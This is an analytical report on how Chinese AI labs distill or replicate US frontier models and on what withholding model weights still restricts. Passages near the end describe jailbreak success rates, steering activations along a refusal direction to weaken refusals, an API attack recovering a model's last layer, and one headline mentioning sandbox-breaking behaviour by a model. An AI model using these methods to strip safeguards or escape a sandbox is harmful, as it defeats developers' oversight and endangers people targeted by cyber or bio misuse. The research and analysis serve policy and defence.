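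The larger counts that Anthropic published in September also need to be compared with model release dates. Anthropic attributed 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days in July to DeepSeek. DeepSeek V4 was already on sale by mid-July, according to the prices in Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), so most of the text from those exchanges can only have helped a later model.

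### Whether Claude Fable 5 helped to train Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, 37 days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 likely had no impact on K3 as a teacher, because the two dates are too close together.

Moonshot had even less time to distill Fable 5 than the gap between the two launches. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within days because of export controls, and after it returned, it was widely available for only about 18 days before K3 appeared, according to a blog post by the software vendor MindStudio. In that time Moonshot would have had to collect and filter the answers, fine-tune a model with 2.8 trillion weights, do the reinforcement learning that normally follows, and test the result.

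Eighteen days is enough to collect a great deal of text, given that Anthropic reported nearly 3 million exchanges from Alibaba in a single day. It may also be enough to add some examples near the end of training. So the agencies could be right that Moonshot took a lot of Fable 5's text and meant it for K3, and Lambert could also be right that the text hardly affected the model released in July. The agencies used "significant" to describe the data and didn't say how the data affected the model.

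K3 may still have benefited from the older Opus models, which received most of Moonshot's requests. Text from those models could have entered K3's training data months before Fable 5 existed.

Moonshot explains its progress differently. Its president, Yutong Zhang, said the company couldn't afford simply to add computing power, so it concentrated on basic research and efficiency. Moonshot claims that K3's new architecture gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of computing, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. If that is true, the architecture alone might have contributed about as much as Epoch AI estimates distillation did. But the figure is Moonshot's own, and outsiders can check the published architecture more easily than the claimed efficiency gain.

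### The size of the gap

The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a capability score C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s. It chooses these numbers so that the model's expected result on the benchmark is close to

σ(s × (C − D))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Capability scores therefore account for how hard each benchmark is, so models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

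Chinese models have trailed US ones on this index by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about four months behind. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

How far K3 lags behind US models depends on the index. SCSP scores K3 at 158 points and Fable 5 at 163. Using preliminary results, scaling01 had earlier estimated K3's score at 155.5, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2. The table gives the lag in months, counting back to when US companies released models as good as K3.

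| Index | Lag behind released US models | Lag according to long-run trends |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4–5.3 months | 6.1 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 months | 2.9 months |

Agent tasks and short programming problems, which are K3's strengths, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Both measures exclude models that US companies have finished but not released, so the real lag may be longer.

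### Why a smaller gap doesn't reveal its cause

SCSP's chart shows a gap between US and Chinese models of roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, and 9 in November 2025. The gap was smallest before any of the campaigns Anthropic has counted, and it grew in a year when the agencies say several companies were distilling US models. This doesn't fit the simple view that more distillation narrows the gap, although the benefits may arrive late and US companies were also improving. SCSP warns that convergence does not establish causation.

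There are many possible causes besides distillation. Followers can see which approaches worked, and they can train for the skills that popular benchmarks measure. K3 is also almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4. scaling01 found that the leading Chinese developers had improved faster than US ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, and considered using this to date the start of large-scale distillation. But scaling01 also lists several of these other explanations, and the possibility that the two fastest Chinese developers were lucky.

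A steady gap doesn't show how much distillation has contributed either. Epoch AI thinks the gap between Chinese models and the leading ones has stayed fairly constant because the difference in computing power has. But the gap would also be steady if distillation kept Chinese models five months behind when they would otherwise be ten.

### Whether benchmarks flatter distilled models

The White House memo of April argued that distilled models only "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". If so, those benchmarks understate how far distilled models trail the originals. OpenAI's mini models, which it very probably distilled from its larger ones, offer some support for this view. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but Epoch AI notes that the mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

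K3's results are uneven too. It beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but those benchmarks included no cybersecurity tests and little serious maths. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model. In a British test, its cyber skills were far behind those of the leading models. The Decoder suggests that both weaknesses could be signs of distillation.

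The maths result is weak evidence of distillation. Competition maths was among the skills that transferred most easily in the controlled experiments, so a heavily distilled model should be fairly good at maths, though FrontierMath is much harder than those tests. Poor cyber skills are better evidence, because US models refuse many cyber requests and so leave a distiller little to copy. But the company may just never have prioritised cyber skills.

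In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) disputes the memo's general claim and offers the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample. A student model can also outperform its teacher. Lambert recalls that Claude Sonnet was once ahead of Claude Opus, and he thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into Sonnet so well.

Even accurate benchmarks can mislead people about what a company could do on its own. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, compare this with the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when US officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead. If Chinese developers rely on US models more than they seem to, they would fall behind faster after losing access to those models than the benchmarks suggest.

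### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The best test of how much distillation has contributed may already be under way. Anthropic reported a large fall in extracted reasoning in October 2026, and OpenAI tightened its protections in November. If these measures hold, Chinese models released in 2027 will have learned from less US reasoning than their predecessors did. The gap on Epoch's index should then grow by about seven points if the lost reasoning was worth six months of progress, at 14 points a year. Lambert and Millidge would presumably expect a much smaller change.

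New chip restrictions could produce the same result. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that Washington said on 16 November it would further limit China's access to advanced chips. Comparing Chinese companies would help separate the two causes, because the chip restrictions affect all of them. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies named ByteDance among the distillers. If DeepSeek and Moonshot slowed down while ByteDance did not, the loss of distillation would be a likely reason. The comparison would fail if ByteDance had also been distilling undetected, or if DeepSeek and Moonshot switched to another good teacher model.

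Researchers could also run CNAS's experiment on a smaller scale. They could train an open-weight base model twice with a full modern recipe, including long reinforcement learning, and add a US model's answers to only one run. OpenAI's comparison of students with and without reasoning traces came close to this, but both of its students learned from the teacher's other outputs. Including a student with no teacher would show how much reinforcement learning can make up for the lack of one, at least at that size.

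The Chinese developers may already know how much distillation contributed to their own models. Companies commonly train small models with and without a new dataset before using it in a large run, and Moonshot and MiniMax would have had good reason to test millions of dollars' worth of Claude's text this way. The results would be better evidence than any count of exchanges, but neither company has published any such results.

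## Replication without access to outputs

If the providers' new protections work, Chinese developers will depend more on their own research. But a rival that never sees a model's outputs still learns something when its developer announces what the model can do.

### What an announcement gives away

Suppose a company could spend 20 million dollars trying to teach a model to reason at length, and success would be worth 100 million. If its researchers think the project has a 10% chance of working, the expected return in millions is

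0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10

and the managers turn it down. Then a competitor announces a model that does exactly this. The researchers now put the chance at 60%, so the expected return is plus 40 million and the managers approve the project, although nobody has told them how the competitor did it.

An announcement can also save time by ruling out approaches that don't work. Suppose there are five possible approaches, only one of them works, and each takes three months to test. Finding it by testing them one at a time takes nine months on average. If the announcement rules out three of the wrong ones, the average falls to four and a half months. Published scores also help, because the company can run the same benchmark on its own models and see how close they come.

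Epoch AI calls the surge of effort that follows a breakthrough a "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon ran a mile in under four minutes once one man had done it. Rivals then work out the method from papers, gossip and researchers who change jobs, such as those who left OpenAI for the French company Mistral.

### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

The best-documented case is o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI announced on 12 September 2024. In the announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI named the general method, large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought. Two charts showed that o1's score on the AIME maths competition kept rising with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. OpenAI also described skills the model had learned, such as correcting its mistakes and trying another approach when one failed, and published a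 few example chains of thought.

OpenAI did not disclose the problems it trained the model on, the reward, the algorithm or the model's size. It gave "competitive advantage" as one reason for hiding the raw reasoning.

The announcement included scores for the full o1, but OpenAI released only an early version, o1-preview. The full model solved 74.4% of AIME problems, compared with 44.6% for o1-preview and 9.3% for the older GPT-4o. API customers could not use the full o1 until December, so rivals knew that 74% was possible about three months before they could buy answers from the model that achieved it.

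OpenAI's hints about o1 let outsiders narrow down how it might work, but not settle on one explanation. *o1 a technical primer*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that readers could reconstruct quite a lot from the announcement, and that o1 worked without a separate search algorithm. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (December 2024), a roadmap for reproducing o1, puts reinforcement learning at the centre but also gives search an important role.

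### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental model described in *DeepSeek-R1*, is the strongest evidence that a rival could reach o1's level without a teacher model. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, V3-Base, without showing it any example solutions.

The model made 16 attempts at each question. A program rewarded each attempt for a correct final answer and, separately, for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. For programming problems, it ran the code on a set of tests. DeepSeek did not use a learned model to grade the reasoning, because it had found that large-scale training teaches a model to exploit such a grader's weaknesses.

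The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt's reward *rᵢ* with the rewards of the other attempts at the same question:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at the earlier divisor question give the correct answer, 21, and rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for a correct attempt and −0.6 for a wrong one. Training makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek needs only the number 21 to compute the rewards, not a worked solution from o1 or anyone else.

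DeepSeek updated R1-Zero 10,400 times, using 512 attempts for each update, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. As R1-Zero's maths scores rose, its responses grew longer and it wrote "wait" more often when rechecking its work. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so to make R1, DeepSeek had people and its V3 model tidy up thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions. It then fine-tuned V3-Base on these solutions, followed by more reinforcement learning and fine-tuning.

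The table compares these models with o1 and with Kimi k1.5, which Moonshot released in the same month as R1. Each company reported its own results, so small differences mean little.

| Test | o1-preview | o1 | R1-Zero | R1 | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 44.6 | 74.4 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 77.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.3 | 77.3 | 75.8 | 71.5 | – |
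| Codeforces (programming contests, percentile) | 62 | 89 | 80 | 96 | 94 |

### Whether DeepSeek used o1's outputs

OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's hidden reasoning. If that is true, R1 is a case of distillation. DeepSeek's paper says that V3-Base learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. The supplement to the peer-reviewed version in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), repeats this.

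DeepSeek also told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek has not published the training data, so outsiders can't check. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said he couldn't be completely sure of this, but that other labs' replications suggested DeepSeek's training method was good enough without OpenAI's text.

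DeepSeek's statements don't rule out that OpenAI's models wrote some of R1's training data. The statement about synthetic data concerns V3-Base, and the denial to the referees concerns reasoning examples. Neither covers the non-reasoning part of V3's fine-tuning data, which R1 also learned from and which might include tasks such as writing. R1-Zero had no fine-tuning, so this doesn't apply to it.

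DeepSeek ran a more direct test on a model too old to have been trained on o1's outputs. Alibaba released that model, Qwen2-Math-7B, in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1. After about 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek's version solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME and 18.1% of the 2025 AIME, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a model's reasoning without any text from a reasoning model. However, 22% is far below R1-Zero's 78%, and this experiment can't show how much of the difference came from V3-Base's size and how much from its training data.

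The dates also make o1 an unlikely main source. DeepSeek released R1 about five weeks after the full o1 reached API customers. Before that, DeepSeek could buy only answers from o1-preview, which R1-Zero beat by 33 points on the AIME. Some of OpenAI's text very probably reached R1 through the web, and the attribution tests that found traces of o1 in R1 don't show whether DeepSeek collected more on purpose. But R1-Zero's maths skills probably didn't depend on OpenAI's text.

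### Kimi k1.5, TinyZero and Open-R1

Moonshot can't have copied Kimi k1.5 from R1, because the two appeared almost together. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi k1.5, China's next o1 competitor* (2025) reported Moonshot's release on 21 January 2025, just after R1's. But k1.5 is weaker evidence than R1-Zero that a rival doesn't need a teacher model, because according to *Kimi k1.5* (2025), Moonshot fine-tuned it on long reasoning examples before reinforcement learning, and a person or a model had to write those.

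Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tried R1-Zero's method on a much smaller scale in a project called TinyZero. They trained a base model with 3 billion weights to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 46 from 3, 7 and 25 (25 + 3 × 7). The model learned to check and revise its attempts, and the computing cost less than $30. Countdown is far easier than the AIME, so TinyZero shows that the method is cheap to try, but not that a small model can match o1.

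Open-R1, a Hugging Face project often mentioned as a replication of R1, mostly achieved distillation. Its team started work within days of R1's release, and after a week had reproduced DeepSeek's reported results on a maths benchmark, according to Hugging Face's *Open-R1*. The team planned to copy DeepSeek's small distilled models first, then the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and finally the whole process. By late May 2025 it had completed only the first step, copying a distilled model using 350,000 of R1's own reasoning traces.

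These projects could start quickly because DeepSeek had published its method and some of its failures. For example, it had tried rewarding individual reasoning steps but abandoned this, partly because it was hard to tell whether a step was correct. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the company "basically showed its hand" by submitting to peer review. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 may have inspired almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025.

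Keeping its own method secret was not enough for OpenAI, because DeepSeek found a method that worked about as well and OpenAI couldn't stop DeepSeek from sharing it.

### How long rivals took in other cases

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have to write proofs. DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training because it is hard to check whether they are correct, so it needed a new way to grade them. In November it released DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model that also reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. The programmer Willison (2025), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2*, writes that proprietary models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had previously dominated this field.

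OpenAI had not released its experimental Olympiad model, so DeepSeek could not have bought the model's answers. The only information DeepSeek had about this model was the announcement and the solutions OpenAI published. It could, however, have used text from OpenAI's other models.

According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months, although little information about the system was public.

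Rivals have been slower on FrontierMath, where, as described earlier, Kimi K3 did worse than the older GPT-5.2 Pro.

| Capability | First shown | Matched by | Delay | Were the first model's outputs on sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning (o1's level on the AIME) | September 2024 | R1 and Kimi k1.5, January 2025 | 4 months | o1-preview's from September, o1's from December |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2, November 2025 | 4 months | Not those of OpenAI's model |
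| Protein structure prediction (AlphaFold 2) | late 2020 | an academic team, approximately | 7 months | No |
| GPT-5.2 Pro's level on FrontierMath | December 2025 | not by Kimi K3, July 2026 | over 7 months | Yes |

In these four cases, access to outputs did not make replication faster. Moonshot could buy GPT-5.2 Pro's answers through resellers for seven months and still scored lower on FrontierMath, while DeepSeek matched the Olympiad result in four months without access to OpenAI's model. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the tasks differ in difficulty. Most of the cases are also famous successes, so the typical delay before replication is probably longer.

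### Computing power, data and engineering

A rival that knows how o1 works still needs a good base model. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on general models with 7 and 16 billion weights, which repeated themselves as their responses grew longer and made no real progress on the AIME. It succeeded only after moving to models with 32 billion weights or more. Qwen2-Math-7B improved despite its small size, probably because Alibaba had trained it specifically for maths.

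Adding reasoning can be cheap for a company that already has a base model. Scientific American reports that training R1 cost 294,000 dollars, on top of about 6 million for the base model. At an assumed 2 dollars per GPU hour, the smaller sum would pay for 147,000 GPU hours, or about 12 days on 500 chips. The reported training cost presumably excludes failed experiments. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that R1 took about a tenth of the computing that o1 did, including the base model, though Epoch calls its o1 estimate speculative.

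Epoch AI nevertheless doubts that copying innovations can make up for having a tenth of a competitor's computing power. A company that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. In that time the leaders, improving by 14 points a year on Epoch's index, would gain about 3.5 points. Companies that copy also still need to run their own experiments, as MiniMax's and Zhipu's spending on them suggests. The leaders can copy too, and if US companies learn as much from DeepSeek's papers as DeepSeek learns from theirs, copying does nothing to offset a tenfold gap in computing power.

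Epoch AI's argument is fairly convincing about who will have the best model, but it supports containment only where a delay of some months is enough. A Chinese company that always trails by six months still gets every capability that its US competitors wanted to contain. The delay might be enough where defenders need the time to fix their software before attackers get a new hacking tool.

Data limits replication as well. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used about 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, all with answers that a program could check. Some took work to prepare. Programming contest sites don't publish their test cases, for example, so DeepSeek had one of its older models write test cases for more than 7,000 problems, then checked them against programs known to be right or wrong. For tasks such as essay writing, no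 program can check the answer reliably, so DeepSeek had to use examples written or labelled by people.

R1 improved unevenly because of engineering problems. It scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with 39.2% for V3, which shares its base model, but only 49.2% on the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with V3's 42.0%. DeepSeek says it had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because evaluating a software repair takes a long time, which slows down training. A developer who knows that a competitor's model can repair software would still face this delay when training its own.

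### What a developer would have to keep secret

OpenAI withheld o1's weights, training method and raw reasoning, but two rivals still reached similar scores in four months. To prevent this kind of replication, OpenAI would also have had to hide how well o1 could reason.

A company that sells a model can't keep the model's capabilities secret. Customers pay for o1 because of what it can do, so OpenAI has to tell them. Even if OpenAI published no scores, any customer could run a maths benchmark through the API and post the result the same day. A developer could sell only to a few customers who promise not to disclose the model's capabilities, but it would lose most of its revenue and would still depend on every customer keeping the promise.

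A developer can prevent rivals from distilling its strongest model by keeping it for internal use, at least for a while. This could also lengthen its lead. If OpenAI had used o1 internally for six months before announcing it, and rivals had still taken four months to match it, its lead would have been ten months. The unreleased model could still be valuable because, as Epoch AI points out, frontier companies can use their best models to speed up their own research.

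The extra time could be shorter than this, though, because rivals may already be working on the same idea. DeepSeek's researchers published GRPO early in 2024, months before OpenAI announced o1. One sentence in their paper could mean that they also ran the Qwen2-Math experiment before the announcement, although it may refer only to the age of the base model. If they ran it that early, they already had good evidence that the approach worked, and OpenAI would have gained little by keeping o1 secret for longer.

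Companies also find it hard to keep a success secret. When OpenAI announced its Olympiad result, it gave its rivals a target months before it planned to sell a model that good at maths. Investors and recruits want to hear about such results, and researchers who change jobs take what they know with them.

Any time a developer gains by restricting access comes from not offering the model at all. Once it opens an API, rivals know what is possible and can start work on replicating it, even if the weights stay private.

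## What withholding the weights still restricts

A rival that trains a student model on Claude's answers, or reaches the same scores through its own research, has a new model with some of Claude's abilities but doesn't have Claude's weights. The difference matters most for dangerous skills such as cyberattacks, because a developer can block them on its own servers but can't control how someone who holds the weights uses the model.

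### Weights and outputs compared

| | Someone with the weights | Someone with only outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Run the original model | Yes, an exact copy | No, only a student that resembles it in some respects |
| Remove its safeguards | Yes | Not the original's, only the student's |
| Avoid the developer's monitoring | Yes | Not while collecting answers, but yes when running the student |
| Read every token probability | Yes | At most 20 per position, and often none |
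| Carry on after a ban | Yes | Loses the teacher, keeps the answers and the student |

Someone who stole the weights of Claude Fable 5 could do more with the model than any of its customers can. Anthropic says that Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and that it uses classifiers to block Fable's dangerous answers. These classifiers are separate AI systems, so a copy of the weights would run without them and have roughly the skills of Mythos.

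The thief could also weaken the refusals that Anthropic trained into the model itself. As *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) explains, refusal in a language model corresponds to a direction *r* in its activations. Someone who runs the model can change the activations *a* at each step:

a′ = a + αr

Steering the model's activations with a negative α makes it refuse less, without further training. An API customer can't do this because the activations never leave the developer's servers.

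Developers can also monitor how a model they host is used, and can withdraw it. Anthropic requires businesses to keep their Mythos and Fable traffic for 30 days so it can look for attacks. Since November 2026 customers have been able to store this traffic on their own cloud services (Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). Anthropic's software scans it from time to time and alerts the company to problems, but Anthropic can't read the conversations. In June Anthropic suspended access to both models, then restored Mythos for selected organisations once the US government allowed it (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). It could not have suspended access to weights that people had already downloaded.

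A distiller regains most of these freedoms once it has trained a student, because it holds the student's weights. It can run the student unobserved, remove its safeguards and publish it. Withholding the teacher's weights therefore mainly limits what the student can do, with little effect on how the distiller uses it.

### The part of a model that leaked through an API

Researchers have occasionally recovered some of a model's weights through its API. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12 respectively.

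In its last step, a language model multiplies *h* internal values by a matrix W to get a raw score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = W · g(p)

Here *p* is the prompt, *g(p)* is the list of internal values and *z* is the list of scores. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*, so the scores can't vary freely. If *h* were 2 and the vocabulary had five tokens, the scores for any third prompt would normally be a weighted sum of the scores for the first two. An attacker can collect lists of scores until every new list is a weighted sum of the old ones. The attacker can then work out *h* from the number of lists needed and use standard algebra to recover W, apart from an unknown *h* × *h* matrix.

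OpenAI's API returned only the top five probabilities, but it let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used this to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside a reference token, until they had probabilities for every token. They estimated that recovering the same layer would cost $2,000 for one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and $8,000 for another. They warned the providers, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the researchers suggested was to refuse requests that both change the scores and ask for probabilities.

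The last layer is a small part of a model. It has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or 0.4% of the total, in a 65-billion-weight LLaMA model on which Carlini and colleagues also tested the attack. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer.

### What a student's owner doesn't get

A student usually falls short of its teacher even at the skills it was meant to learn, as DeepSeek's best small student did on competition maths. It may also miss rare skills entirely. If one request in 100,000 calls for a particular skill, a distiller with 150,000 ordinary exchanges, the number in DeepSeek's first reported campaign, would have 1.5 examples of it on average and a 22% chance of having none. With 13 million exchanges, it would have about 130 examples.

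A distiller who knows about a skill can prompt the teacher model for examples of it. But nobody has a full list of what a new model can do, and users often discover abilities months after its release. Someone with the weights already has those abilities and can look for them at any time, while a distiller has to query the teacher model again, and it may no longer be available.

The teacher model may also refuse requests that would demonstrate a skill. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on such refusals to withhold cyberattack skills, and Anthropic also relies on them for much of biology.

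### How OpenAI and Anthropic restrict dangerous skills

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) puts GPT-6 Astra in the company's "Critical" category for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Ordinary customers get a version that refuses such work. OpenAI planned to offer the advanced functions to a small group of testers first and then through Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders.

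OpenAI set up that tier in August and gave its members GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A higher tier, Daybreak Red, offered a specialised model for advanced vulnerability research and for checking that an exploit works. That model's successor, GPT-6 Cyber, went first to a limited number of Red customers in November (The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026)).

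Anthropic sells Fable to everyone and limits direct access to Mythos mostly to organisations it has vetted. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access for security teams. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that if an ordinary customer asks Fable 5.2 to write an exploit, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, and that Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. Enterprise customers outside the vetting programme can still use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws.

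Unlike a refusal, Anthropic's substitution gives a distiller an answer, but the answer comes from a weaker model, so the student model can't learn Fable's cyber skills from it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with the same substitution for requests it suspects are distillation attempts, and it tells users when another model has answered.

### Whether a distiller can copy a skill that the teacher refuses to show

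A refusal contains no technique, so a student model trained on refusals can learn only to refuse. Zhipu abandoned its attempt to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills, which suggests that blocking can work. However, the evidence is thin, because no published experiment seems to have tested whether a student can acquire an attack skill that its teacher withholds.

A distiller can try to get past the refusals. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If every other request produced a useful answer, a distiller would need about 12,000 attempts to get 1,000 examples from Astra, and about 2,400 from Sol. The real numbers should be much higher, because these figures leave out OpenAI's classifiers and account bans. Anthropic says outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (one that works on almost any request) for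 Fable 5 and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

The distiller may not need examples of attacks. Repairing software and attacking it both require understanding how code fails, and providers can't stop selling help with repairs. General models are also almost as good at finding flaws as the most restricted ones. When Anthropic asked its models to rediscover 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%. A student model that has learned to program well can practise attacks through reinforcement learning, because a program can check whether an exploit works.

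Refusals probably protect biological capabilities better. Checking a biological design can take weeks in a laboratory, so a student can't practise in the same way, and specialist knowledge transferred poorly in the controlled experiments. But Anthropic also reports that its Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's shell, although it had not explicitly trained them for the task. If this ability comes from general reasoning, a strong enough student might develop it without being trained on the teacher's answers about biology.

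### Whether students inherit the teacher's safeguards

Anthropic argued in February that distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that this worries him much more than the commercial threat, according to the Russian report *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). Anthropic's claim is clearly right about classifiers and monitoring, which are part of its service and can't pass to a student model through text, but the evidence about trained refusals is more complicated.

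Distillation can transfer some refusals, as Gudibande and colleagues found with ChatGPT, but it can also damage refusals the student already had. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues trained small students on about 15,000 harmless instructions, using both reference answers and a larger model's token probabilities. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests from the HarmBench test that succeeded against each student.

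| Student | Before training | After training on reference answers only | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

The teachers came from the same model families as the students, and their developers had also trained them to refuse, so the students were not simply copying teachers that lacked this training. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened refusals, which suggests that almost any further training can do so. Leaving out the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply reduced the effect, although Llama's figure still rose to 29.8%.

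*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) studied how student models behave when a goal conflicts with someone's safety. Tang and Yen made two versions of a Qwen teacher, one more willing to accept harm and one less, and had both answer the same science and maths questions. They kept only correct answers, none of which involved harmful requests or refusals. In a test of business decisions, a student of the harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 31% of cases, and a student of the harm-avoiding teacher did so in 59%.

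The effect also appeared in students from other model families. This weakens the earlier conclusion that a distiller has little reason to worry about hidden traits when its base model differs from the teacher's. But the effect was much less consistent with a Mistral teacher, and Tang and Yen found no consistent effect on whether students refused harmful requests. A student might therefore pick up some of Claude's caution in making decisions and still write malware when asked.

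Other results are also mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared a model distilled from a reasoning teacher with an ordinary instruction-tuned one. In one privacy test, the distilled model leaked information in 50% of cases, compared with 97% for the instruction-tuned model, but it also agreed with stereotypes about twice as often. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that a more capable teacher doesn't reliably produce a safer student, even when researchers distill safe behaviour on purpose.

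A distilled model may therefore keep or lose the original model's safeguards. The student's owner can add safety training afterwards or leave it out. If the owner publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can undo any safety training.

### How long a restriction delays an uncontrolled copy

Suppose a developer finishes a model with a dangerous skill and holds it back for *h* months before release. If rivals need another *r* months to match it with a model that the developer doesn't control, the total delay is

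T = h + r

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models lagged by about four months, and the AI Security Institute's estimate for cyber tasks went up to seven months.

| Months held back | Total delay with a 4-month lag | Total delay with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 11 |
| 6 | 10 | 13 |

The middle row matches Anthropic's handling of Mythos. Amodei said the company originally planned to release it in February 2026 but delayed wide access by four months to build better protections.

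A hold can add less than its full length, because independent researchers can start as soon as the developer announces the model. Let *d* be the months that distillers need after the release and *i* the months that independent researchers need after the announcement. The delay is then whichever is shorter:

T = min(h + d, i)

If a developer holds a model back for six months, distillers need four months to copy it after release, and outside researchers need eight months to reproduce it without access, the first uncontrolled copy arrives in month eight. It comes from the researchers, since the distillers would not finish until month ten. Without the hold, the distillers would have finished in month four, so the six-month hold delays the first copy by only four months.

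Theft of the weights shortens the delay much further, because the thief doesn't have to train a model. If someone steals the weights in the model's first month, an uncontrolled copy exists from that month, however long the developer planned to withhold them. The delay may be longer than modeled for a skill in which rivals lag further than usual, as Kimi K3 did in cyber tests.

### What defenders can do in the meantime

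Defenders with early access can look for flaws and fix them before attackers have equally good tools. Some of the organisations in Anthropic's pilot programme for Mythos reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The organisations counted these themselves, and Anthropic has not said how many were serious or how many they fixed. One participant, the consultancy Booz Allen, said a single analyst reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, work that would previously have taken a larger team months.

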